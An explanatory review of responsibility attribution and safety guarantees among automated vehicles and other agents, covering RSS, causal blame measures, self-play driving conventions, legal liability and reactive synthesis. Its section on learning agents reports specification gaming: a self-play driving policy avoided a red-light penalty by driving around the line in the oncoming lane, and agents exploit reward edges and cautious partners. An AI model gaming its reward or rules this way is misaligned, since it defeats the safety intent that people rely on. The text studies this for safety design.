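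RSS contains a concept that could close this gap. Under RSS, a situation is unreasonable if two agents could have reached it only through an improper response by at least one of them. Just before it swerved, the leader was in such a situation, travelling at 20 m/s only 15 metres from a stationary car. If RSS held agents responsible for crashes that follow from unreasonable situations they create, the leader would be to blame. RSS would also need a limit on how remote an agent can be from a crash and still be blamed, since one sudden manoeuvre can lead to collisions much further back.

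### When each car has its own blame time

To judge whether a car responded in time, an investigator needs the danger threshold time, which Roohi and colleagues call the blame time. They calculate it for each car from that car's own delayed observations, so two cars in the same encounter can have different blame times.

For example, suppose car 2 drifts towards car 1, which keeps to a straight line. Each knows its own position at once but sees the other 0.4 seconds late. Car 2 can tell immediately when the sideways distance becomes unsafe, because car 1's sideways position has not changed. Car 1 can tell only 0.4 seconds later. If both have a response time of 1 second and car 1 responds 1.2 seconds after the distance became unsafe, car 1 is on time by its own blame time but late by car 2's. An investigator would therefore need a record of each car's sensor delays as well as its movements,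 and a rule about which blame time to use.

### Degrees of responsibility

The simple counterfactual test fails when no single change would have prevented the harm. Suppose two cars are driving towards each other in one lane and will crash unless both brake. If neither brakes, neither driver could have prevented the crash alone, so neither driver's failure to brake counts as a cause under the test.

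Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause solves this by allowing other facts to change too. The definition describes an event with variables, such as whether each car brakes and whether they crash, and equations for how the variables depend on each other. Car 1's failure to brake is a cause if the crash would have depended on it after some change to the other variables, with conditions that rule out contrived changes. If car 2 had braked, the crash would have depended on car 1, so car 1's failure is a cause. Car 2's failure is a cause for the same reason. A version that Halpern published in 2015 allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values, which makes the cause both failures together.

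*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) adds a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the agent. In the head-on crash, *k* is 1, so each car's responsibility is 1/2. At the stop sign, either car could have prevented the crash alone, so *k* is 0 and each car's responsibility is 1. In an 11–0 vote, each voter's responsibility is 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote could decide the result. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they do not directly determine how to divide damages.

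Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected given what it believed before it acted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also take into account what it would have cost to act differently. Compared with a particular alternative, an agent's blameworthiness is

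*δ*(*N* − *c*)/*N*

where *δ* is how much the agent believed its action raised the probability of the outcome, and *c* is the extra cost of the alternative. The number *N* reflects how important it is to avoid the outcome relative to that cost. If an agent has several alternatives, its blameworthiness is the largest of these values.

### Two cars on a snowy junction

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two cars approaching a snowy junction where neither has priority. Car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails to stop 60% of the time when it brakes. They crash unless at least one stops. The probability of a crash is therefore 1 if neither brakes, 0.2 if only car 1 does, 0.6 if only car 2 does, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both do.

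Suppose neither car brakes. Ignoring costs, car 1's blameworthiness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if its driver was sure car 2 would not brake, and 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if the driver was sure it would. The corresponding figures for car 2 are 0.4 and 0.08. Blameworthiness depends heavily on what each driver expected, which an investigator may not be able to find out.

Mu and Najib avoid this problem with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It adds the agents to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each contributes when it joins. Agents who have not yet joined do whatever makes a crash least likely. For two cars, this is the average of the two cases above, so car 1's responsibility is (0.8 + 0.48)/2 = 0.64 and car 2's is (0.4 + 0.08)/2 = 0.24. Each value equals the blameworthiness of a driver who thought the other was equally likely to brake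 or not.

The two shares add up to 0.88, which is the avoidable part of the risk. The remaining 0.12 is nobody's responsibility, because the cars might have crashed even if both had braked. Agents with identical contributions always get equal shares, and an agent that makes no difference gets none. If both cars brake and slide into each other, neither is responsible. Unless someone has set lower braking values for snow, both could be to blame under RSS, because it requires a minimum rate of braking and not just an attempt to brake.

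Car 1 bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. This fits the intuition that people who can prevent harm should do so, but it can penalise careful owners. If car 2 had winter tyres that made it certain to stop, its responsibility for not braking would rise from 0.24 to 0.6, and car 1's would fall from 0.64 to 0.4. The calculation covers only the choice at the junction, not any earlier duty to fit suitable tyres.

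Mu and Najib also study agents that each maximise their expected payoff minus *λ* times their responsibility, where the weight *λ* sets how much responsibility counts against payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Mu and Najib prove that a computer can find such equilibria using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, if the outcome is a safety property or is about reaching some state.

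Their example sets *λ* to 10 and gives an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. These probabilities are unreliable because the formulas behind them imply that the cars never crash if neither brakes, whereas in the original example a crash is then certain.

The original probabilities give a different equilibrium. Braking is worth 3 to car 1 and 1 to car 2, not braking is worth 2 and 3, and a crash subtracts 3 and 1. If these values are simply added, car 1 always brakes and car 2 never does, because car 2's responsibility for not braking is only 0.08 when car 1 brakes. Car 2 starts to brake only if *λ* is above 24. Responsibility that is fair by this measure can therefore be too small to change what an agent does. Mu and Najib report no experiments, and their method covers only strategies that ignore what happened earlier.

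### Attribution during training

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses attribution before any crash, to decide which learning agents should change their behaviour most. In its simulation, automated cars learn to merge from a slip road into traffic that includes simulated human drivers. For each action a car could take, a learned model generates eight possible futures for that car and the other automated cars, and the method averages the two worst to estimate the risk. A car's responsibility is how much riskier its action was than what a more cautious version of its policy would have done. If the action exposes a neighbour to a risk of 5 and the cautious policy would have exposed it to 3, the difference is 2, which the method weights by how strongly the car influences that neighbour. Making one neighbour safer doesn't reduce a car's responsibility for endangering another.

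By this measure, a car can be responsible for danger to others even if it is in no danger itself, like the leader that swerved around the stationary car. A car can also be responsible without having broken a rule.

When a planned update would exceed the safety budget, cars with more responsibility have to reduce their risk by more. The program caps each required reduction at half of what it estimates a single update could achieve. If the cars can't meet all the requirements together, the program lowers the requirements in steps and then drops them. It rejects the update if the cars would still exceed the budget. After training, the cars drive without the prediction models.

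Teng and colleagues tested three training runs on 100 episodes each. In the densest traffic, with 8 to 10 vehicles, every car on the slip road merged without a crash in 31.00% of episodes, compared with 18.67% for the best competing method. More than two thirds of episodes still failed, many of them because cars did not merge, even though nobody crashed. The crash rate was lower than that of the best competing method at each density, by 14% in light traffic, 53% in medium traffic and 56% in dense traffic.

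These comparisons are between whole systems, and CARGO also rewards cars for helping their teammates, so the figures do not measure the effect of attributing responsibility. The safety budget limits only expected cost, like the budget in Cao and colleagues' method. Teng and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that the program never underestimates cost, and they acknowledge that the margin they add to the estimates does not ensure this.

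### Finding the agent that caused a team's failure

Teams of language-model agents leave detailed written logs, but it can be hard to tell from them which agent caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 such teams. They use a counterfactual test, defining the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Human annotators marked the agent and step responsible in each log. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Newer models may do better than those of 2025, but these results are a reason to check a language model's verdict before relying on it.

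Designers can make such investigations easier by recording in advance who is responsible for each unproved assumption. For the 56.5-metre gap, a regulator might be responsible for the front car's braking limit, the manufacturer for the rear car's response time, and a sensor supplier for the delay. Designers also learn before a crash if nobody is willing to take responsibility for an assumption.

### What a court would decide

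Courts can divide fault in ways that RSS cannot. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury in 2025 held Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash and the driver two thirds. The driver had been using Tesla's driver-assistance system and was reaching for a dropped phone.

Some laws provide compensation for victims before fault is settled. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay if an insured automated car causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim's compensation therefore depends mainly on what caused the accident, and fault matters when the insurer tries to recover the money. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and makes a company answerable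 to the regulator for the car's driving.

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, courts presume that it was defective. But a manufacturer that met every requirement can still be liable. It has a defence if the legal requirement made the product defective, which could matter if regulators prescribed an exact braking limit that turned out to be wrong. The manufacturer also remains fully liable to the victim even if another person's conduct contributed to the harm.

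American courts likewise generally treat compliance with safety standards as evidence, but not proof, that a product was safe. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law.

A log showing that a car made every proper response would therefore help its manufacturer, but it would not settle the case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care, and a court could prefer another or reject the numbers used. In the crash with the hidden stationary car, for example, the follower complied with RSS by staying 56.5 metres behind the leader, but it could not stop within 76.5 metres. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, and never to get closer to the vehicle in front than their overall stopping distance. Breaking this advice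 is not in itself an offence, but a claimant can rely on it in court, so the owner of the stationary car could argue that the follower was too close to the leader.

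## Whether learning agents keep to a convention

A designer whose safety proof relies on a rule has to judge in advance whether other agents will follow it, which is harder when those agents learn their behaviour. Drift is a change in learned behaviour that violates what others assume about the agent. Agents can drift because another convention works just as well, because they can exploit a partner that always gives way, or because their reward favours behaviour at the edge of what the rules allow.

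### Several conventions work equally well

Two robots that learn to pass each other in a corridor earn the same reward whether both keep right or both keep left, so chance may decide which convention they learn. Many driving programs learn by self-play, in which one policy controls every car in a simulation, so each car meets only copies of itself and any convention the copies share will work. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that such agents have no reason to prefer one side of the road. They may also drive closer together than people find comfortable, because the other cars react as they do.

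Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The reward penalised collisions and crossing red lights, but not failing to yield. They then tested the policy in 63 scenes in which one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. The cars had learned a reliable way to decide who goes first that differed from the traffic rule.

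This worked when the policy drove among copies of itself. In the CARLA simulator, where the other cars instead follow programmed rules, Sisask and colleagues inspected 117 stop-sign violations by the policy. In most of them, nobody was in the way or the car stopped to yield in the wrong place. In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. A proof that assumes side-road traffic gives way would not guarantee safety around such a driver.

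### The crossing game

A simple game illustrates how a careful car can invite others to break a rule. The numbers are invented and do not come from traffic data. Two cars reach a crossing at the same time, and each can yield or go. Yielding earns 0. Going earns 2 if the other car yields and −10 if both go. If the other car yields with probability *p*, the average reward for going is

2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 10

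which is positive only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the other car yields 80% of the time, going earns −0.4 on average and it is better to yield. If it yields 90% of the time, going earns 0.8.

Without a rule about who goes first, each car might yield with probability 5/6. Neither could do better by changing its behaviour alone, and they would crash in one encounter out of 36. A priority rule prevents these crashes as long as both cars follow it.

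Suppose one car is known to avoid every crash it can, as rule 5 of RSS requires. If it has enough room to stop, *p* is 1 and going always earns 2. A driver or learning agent that cares only about this reward will go every time, even when the careful car has priority. To remove this incentive, the careful car would have to refuse to yield at least one time in six, even when this causes a crash. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Millard-Ball, who predicted widespread exploitation of automated cars that always yield.

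The temptation to go also depends on whether drivers can recognise an automated car. Suppose human drivers yield 70% of the time at this crossing and automated cars always yield. A driver who can't tell them apart gains by going only if more than 44% of the cars are automated, but one who can gains by going whenever they meet an automated car, however few there are.

The careful car's willingness to yield does not help if the car cannot stop. If ice reduces *p* to 0.8, going earns −0.4 on average, but a driver who learned the habit on dry roads may find this out only by crashing.

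### Driving at the edge of what the rules allow

A learning agent has no reason to leave a safety margin unless doing so increases its expected reward. Suppose a car gets more reward the closer it follows the car ahead, but is penalised if the gap falls below the 56.5 metres of the RSS example. If the gap is normally distributed around the car's target with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a car that aims for exactly 56.5 metres is too close half of the time. If it aims for 58.5 metres, it is too close about 2% of the time. The car will learn to leave the extra 2 metres only if the penalty outweighs the reward for following more closely.

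Reinforcement learning also usually gives less weight to later rewards, so agents hurry. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, compared drivers trained purely by self-play with drivers whose training included some human data. The pure self-play drivers finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the others, and sometimes drove through narrow gaps where the others waited.

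Agents can also find gaps in the wording of a rule. In the simulator that Sisask and colleagues used for training, a red light was a line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in CARLA. The policy also learned to rely on other drivers to cooperate, and in CARLA it sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was coming towards it. Both cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road.

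### Self-play drivers in human traffic

Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured how much a driving policy trained by self-play depends on meeting copies of itself. They trained policies on 200 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested them on 10,000 others. In one test the policy controlled every vehicle, and in the other it controlled only one while the rest repeated their recorded movements.

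They also tried to keep the policy close to human driving. They trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained a new policy by self-play with a penalty for deviating from that network. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up

*τ*(*a*) log(*τ*(*a*)/*π*(*a*))

over all actions *a*, where *τ*(*a*) is the probability that the imitating network takes the action and *π*(*a*) the probability that the new policy does. It is zero if the two always agree. If the network brakes in half of all similar situations and the policy in only 5%, with no other differences, it is 0.83.

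Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with a much faster simulator and about 63 years of simulated driving per policy. They classed a collision as at-fault if the tested car caused it.

| Year | Human data used | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recorded traffic | At-fault collisions with recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | 8.94% | 27.30% | – |
| 2024 | 30 minutes | 6.40% | 14.65% | – |
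| 2026 | None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 2026 | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 2026 | 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

In both studies, policies trained without human data collided about three times as often with recorded traffic as with copies of themselves. Most of the improvement between the studies came without human data, so better training reduced collisions even though it did not close this gap.

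In a 2026 test, thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but total collisions by only about a quarter. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3% of scenes, and scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Some of the extra collisions may be artificial, because the recorded vehicles cannot react and can drive into a car that is slower than the one in the recording. For the same reason, the test cannot show whether people would exploit the car.

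The human data also made at-fault collisions less severe. The share involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% without the data to 2.0% with it, though that 2.0% is only about one collision. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate with human data was still 2.1% to 2.8%.

Both studies took their human data from the vehicle that recorded each scene, because its movements are measured most accurately. Cornelisse and Vinitsky describe that vehicle as autonomous, so software may have done some of the "human" driving. Other researchers have used larger models of recorded driving as the anchor, as in *SPACeR* (2025). *TerraZero* (2026) argues that such anchors limit drift, but that imitating recorded driving during self-play also keeps a policy from exploring freely beyond that driving.

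### Training with many kinds of partner

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy among copies of itself that behaved differently from each other, without using human data. Each simulated driver received its own random weights for goals such as avoiding collisions and obeying red lights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. No driver could see another's weights, so the policy had to cope with all these kinds of driver. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training.

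The researchers then tested the policy among rule-based cars that followed the paths of recorded drivers. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, or 0.4%. They judged that five of these were avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed 55.6% of the collisions to unavoidable behaviour by the other cars, and 41.7% to scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians already in contact. In a separate test, copies of the policy with settings that put safety first averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That result is mainly evidence of how well careful copies coordinate with each other. The collision rate in the first test is better evidence about safety among unfamiliar drivers, although the test was simulated and the researchers assessed fault themselves.

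Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that longer training does not make up for a lack of variety among the other drivers. Their self-play drivers hardly ever caused collisions with copies of themselves, but caused about ten times as many with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. The collision rate with those cars did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of experience. Adding reward terms for comfort and staying in lane widened the gap between the two collision rates.

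Random weights do not guarantee success either. Sisask and colleagues used them too, but their better policy collided in 2.2% of scenes on the benchmark where the policy from Cusumano-Towner's team collided in 0.4%. Sisask's policy was about a tenth of the size and had 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500, so it may have trained too little. The training data also suggest that one careful driver can prevent only some collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the two cars was in the tenth with the lowest weight on avoiding them, although fewer than a fifth of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference.

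Making a policy more cautious does not reliably replace training it with varied partners. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a cautious version of their driver collided slightly more often than a normal one, and they suspect its hesitation in dense traffic caused dangerous situations.

### Conventions in groups of language models

Programs that communicate in words can also form conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 agents, all running the same language model, played a naming game. In each game, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see the results of their own last five games, but their instructions did not mention a wider group.

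With all four models tested, the groups settled on a single letter. With three of the models, this took at most about 15 population rounds, each covering many games across the whole group. The groups then kept to their letter indefinitely. Testing one agent alone did not show which letter a group would choose. In games with two letters, agents with no memory showed no clear preference, yet the groups favoured one letter.

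Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter. Earlier experiments with people had pointed to a threshold of about 25%. With one model, groups that started on the less favoured letter switched without any committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) confirms that the threshold depends on which convention is already in place. The threshold can vary a lot from run to run in small groups but is stable in large ones, so designers of large systems could in principle measure it.

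These experiments test only coordination. Both agents lose a few points when their choices don't match, and neither can gain at the other's expense. When a mismatch causes a crash, even switching between two equally good conventions is dangerous. If 10% of the robots in a building started keeping left while the rest kept right, 18% of random encounters in a corridor would pair robots that follow different rules. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also warns that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations, so the thresholds are a poor guide to how human drivers would change their habits.

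### How people respond to automated cars

Field studies of human drivers offer some support for the crossing game. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* describes an experiment by Soni and colleagues in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an automated car. Soni and colleagues attributed this to drivers exploiting the car's defensive behaviour. Wen and colleagues found shorter following times behind automated cars in Waymo's recordings, and Rahmati and colleagues found the same in a test with an instrumented car. At 20 m/s, following half a second closer shortens the gap by 10 metres.

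The evidence that people respond to automated cars is fairly consistent, but the evidence that they exploit them is weaker. For example, drivers might follow an automated car more closely because they expect it to brake smoothly. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites researchers who argue that drivers' reactions depend on their trust in the technology rather than on how the car behaves. It also cites a study in which aggressive drivers were more likely to exploit automated cars, so an average over all drivers may hide the drivers who matter most.

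The controlled field tests were small. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) mentions one with nine drivers and another with 18 drivers, and notes doubts about whether such results apply to ordinary traffic. It also describes an experiment in which people drove differently only when they could recognise the automated car, as the crossing game would predict.

In simulators, researchers can vary the automated car's behaviour directly. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, found that people responded significantly differently to cars that yielded, cars that did not, and cars that adapted to the driver. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants said they were more careful around cars that seemed reckless. This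 caution also fits the game, in which a driver yields when the other is unlikely to.

Smaller gaps and shorter following times are warning signs, but they don't show that crashes have increased. The Waymo figures cited by the UK government show far fewer injuries than would be expected with human drivers, so any exploitation by other drivers has not cancelled out that fleet's safety benefits. Drivers could still adapt further as automated cars become more common.

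### What can hold a convention in place

Human data makes a policy more compatible with human drivers, but a penalty only discourages deviations. A shared mask removes the forbidden action, so an agent can't take it however much reward it would bring. The evidence about safety is strongest for masks, which have a proof as well as tests such as Melcer's, but the proof covers only groups in which every agent uses them. Masks still allow some exploitation, since a robot with the right of way can keep using it while its partner waits, but the partner loses time rather than crashing.

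Repeated interaction can help agents keep to a convention if they remember each other. Suppose two delivery robots meet at the same crossing every day and take turns, so each earns 2 every other day. A robot that goes when it should yield gains 2, but it loses 4 if the other responds by taking the cheater's next two turns. Cheating therefore leaves a robot worse off as long as the two are likely to keep meeting. But this response is dangerous, because both may go and lose 10 each. The groups in the naming game kept their conventions through repeated play without such threats, but their agents had nothing to gain from cheating.

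Two drivers on a public road may never meet again, so someone else would have to punish a driver who breaks the rule. In the crossing game, a driver who takes priority from a car that always yields gains 2. If the police catch one such driver in ten, the fine has to be worth more than 20 to outweigh the gain. Automated cars could make detection more likely, because they record what happens around them.

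Experiments with language models give some evidence that sanctions can support a convention. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which groups of language models sustained cooperation and responded to institutions that impose sanctions. Sanctions also require agents who are willing to enforce them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents, through conversation alone, developed norms for punishing those who failed to punish rule-breakers. These results are about cooperation, so they do not show how large a fine would keep a driver from taking a gap in traffic.

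## What remains of a guarantee after a violation

Once another agent has broken a rule that a proof relies on, the statement "if *A* holds, then *G* holds" is still true, but it no longer rules out any outcome, including a crash. Fines may discourage drivers from breaking the rule, but they come too late to protect the car behind a driver who has broken it.

Abadi and Lamport's contracts preserve more, because the guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. Suppose both robots in the corridor keep right for 40 steps and the second swerves at step 41. The contract still covers the first 40 steps and requires the first robot to keep right at step 41. It requires nothing from step 42 on, and what happens then depends on how much room the robots have left.

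### A front car that brakes too hard

In the 56.5-metre example, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s, a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 leaves the rear car 5 metres too little room to stop in the worst case. A car braking at *b* has a speed of √(2*bs*) when it is *s* metres from stopping. The rear car brakes at 4 m/s², so it reaches the front car at √(2 × 4 × 5) = √40, or about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The front car has been standing still for almost three seconds by then, so this is also the speed of the impact.

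If *B*′ is the front car's actual braking, the shortfall is *u*²/2*B* − *u*²/2*B*′, and the impact speed is

*u*√(*b*(1/*B* − 1/*B*′))

As *B*′ grows, this approaches *u*√(*b*/*B*), which is about 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) in the example. Even if the front car stops instantly, the rear car can't hit it faster than that, provided the rear car started at the safe distance and responded properly. The response time doesn't appear in the formula because the safe distance already allows for it.

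The table includes the weakest and strongest brakes among the six production cars that Weast listed. The last column gives the constant braking the rear car would need from the end of its response time to just avoid the impact.

| Front car's braking (m/s²) | Rear car is short by (m) | Impact speed if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² (m/s) | Braking that avoids the impact (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.19 (1996 Honda Civic) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
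| 10 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 12.57 (2018 Porsche 911 GT3) | 9.1 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Instant stop | 25.0 | 14.1 | 6.8 |

The violation does limited damage, because at 6.3 m/s the rear car has only about 8% of the kinetic energy it had at its top speed of 22 m/s. If the front car stops instantly, the rear car hits it with 41% of that energy, which is far more serious, but the rear car could avoid even this crash by braking harder than the minimum.

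### One agent without a mask

The shields of Adalat and colleagues leave no such reserve in their two-agent example. The first robot may play 1 and go in only because the second is committed to playing 0 and waiting. If someone installs a second robot without a mask, it can play 1 at the same step as the first, and the pair then takes the forbidden joint action (1, 1). This happens in a single step, so the first robot, which has done nothing wrong, has no shrinking gap from which to detect the danger.

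If the first robot enters in 90% of encounters and the unmasked robot independently enters in 5%, they crash in 4.5% of encounters. Over 20 encounters, the chance of at least one crash is about 60%.

A harmless breach also ends the guarantee. Suppose the second, unmasked robot plays 1 while the first happens to play 0. The joint action (0, 1) is safe, but it breaks the second robot's promise to always play 0, and nothing that robot does later can repair this. The pair has left the winning region, so the first robot has no certified mask from the next step onward. The agents can't switch to another contract until the next episode.

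A designer could add a fallback mask that contains only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does. In this example the mask would contain only 0, so if the first robot adopted it after the harmless breach, it could never take part in (1, 1). This works only if the robot notices the breach and a safe action exists at that moment. In the Pressure Plate task, a runner that has gone through a door relies on a holder to stay on a plate and keep the door open. If the holder steps off, no mask for the runner will reopen the door.

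### The evasive layer of RSS

As a second layer of protection, RSS requires a car to take evasive action when another road user does not respond properly and a legal manoeuvre exists. To find such a manoeuvre, the car has to predict what the violator will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use what they call a naive prediction, in which the violator keeps its current acceleration or, if it is slowing down, keeps slowing until it stops and then stays still. The manoeuvre has to avoid this predicted motion and end the danger within a fixed planning time.

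In the car-following example, the rear car may brake at up to 8 m/s², so it could avoid all four crashes in the table. Any car behind it must be prepared for it to brake that hard, so the manoeuvre breaks no duty to anybody else. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car also has time to notice the problem. It could brake at 4 m/s² for the first three seconds after its response time, then at 6.7 m/s², and still avoid the crash. If the front car stops instantly, the rear car must reach the full 8 m/s² within half a second of the end of its response time.

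Swerving is often too slow to help in an emergency. With the sideways acceleration limit of 0.2 m/s² from the earlier example, a car needs about four and a half seconds to move 2 metres to the side.

Sometimes no permitted manoeuvre exists. Suppose the front car stops instantly, there are cars on both sides, and the road is so slippery that the rear car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², when it would need 6.8 m/s² to avoid the collision. The definition covers only manoeuvres that prevent a collision, so the rear car's duty reverts to braking at 4 m/s² or harder. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the front car at 14.1 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to 11.4 m/s, but these definitions don't require it. A designer should add this requirement, since the extra braking has no downside when the car behind has enough room.

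The naive prediction can also be wrong because the violator reacts. Suppose your car is travelling at 20 m/s and the car beside it drifts into your lane. Your car brakes to let the other move in ahead. If the other driver sees the danger and brakes just as hard, hoping to drop in behind, the two cars stay side by side. Your car now predicts that the other will keep braking, so it plans to hold its speed and pull ahead. If the other driver changes plan at the same moment, the cars remain side by side.

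Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the evasive layer does no harm when everyone complies, because Lemma 5 still holds, but they don't prove that an evasive manoeuvre succeeds against a violator that adapts. A car could plan for a set of possible reactions, as Althoff and Dolan's method does, instead of a single prediction, but fewer manoeuvres would then pass the check.

### What to ask of a system whose assumptions have failed

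Bloem and colleagues, in their 2014 survey of assumptions, imagine an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When the 101st plane arrives, the assumption fails, and a system that an algorithm built only to satisfy the implication might stop serving every plane. They set four goals for a better system:

- **Be correct.** Fulfil the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
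- **Don't be lazy.** Fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even after an assumption has failed.
- **Never give up.** If the worst case would defeat the system, it should still try, because the worst case may not happen.
- **Cooperate.** Help the other agents to fulfil the assumptions, or at least don't prevent them from doing so.

Standard synthesis meets only the first goal, and Bloem and colleagues find that every alternative they examined falls short of at least one. RSS's evasive layer addresses the second and third goals, although a car that brakes at only 4 m/s² before an unavoidable crash is lazy in Bloem and colleagues' sense. The certified shields are correct and rely on close cooperation, but they define no behaviour after a breach.

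Many synthesis methods use GR(1), a restricted class of specifications for which computers can construct systems efficiently. In GR(1) synthesis, a system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, much as in Abadi and Lamport's contracts. The system therefore can't break a safety guarantee early because it expects to force the environment into a violation later. It can still avoid meeting a liveness guarantee by forcing the environment to break an assumption. Suppose the system must eventually grant each request, and the environment must keep making requests forever but may not repeat one until the system has granted it. If the system never grants anything, the environment has to break one of its assumptions, and the system counts as successful.

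Other methods limit the damage after a violation. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) extends a synthesis tool so that finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. *Synthesizing robust systems* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) requires a system to return to normal operation with as few errors as possible, and to still fulfil as many guarantees as possible if liveness assumptions fail.

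These results suit a controller that can make an error and recover. For example, a device that can grant only one request at a time might receive two at once, ignore one and then carry on as usual. The results give much weaker protection against collisions, because they allow a finite number of violations, and a single crash is within that limit. A car designer could use them for a requirement such as keeping a two-second gap, which a car can restore after losing it, but would need a stronger guarantee for "never collide".

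The survey also covers strategies for when the system can't be sure of success. Faella calls a strategy admissible if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some case. By this standard, a car on a slippery road with nobody behind it should brake as hard as it can, because harder braking avoids a collision for more of the front car's possible behaviours. A system can also call a human operator for help. Li and colleagues' method compares the environment's behaviour with that of a worst-case opponent and gives a warning a fixed number of steps before a possible failure. In the following example, fewer than five seconds pass between the front car's violation and the impact, so a person who wasn't already watching the road might be unable to help.

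### How many violations, and by whom

*Resilience to intermittent assumption violations in reactive synthesis* (Ehlers and Topcu, 2014) allows for agents that occasionally break a rule and then return to following it. According to Bloem and colleagues' summary, the method builds *k*-resilient systems, which keep their guarantees as long as no more than *k* violations of the safety assumptions happen between violation-free periods that are long enough for the system to recover. The method can also treat assumptions differently. If tolerating violations of one assumption rules out tolerating violations of another, it gives the designer every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

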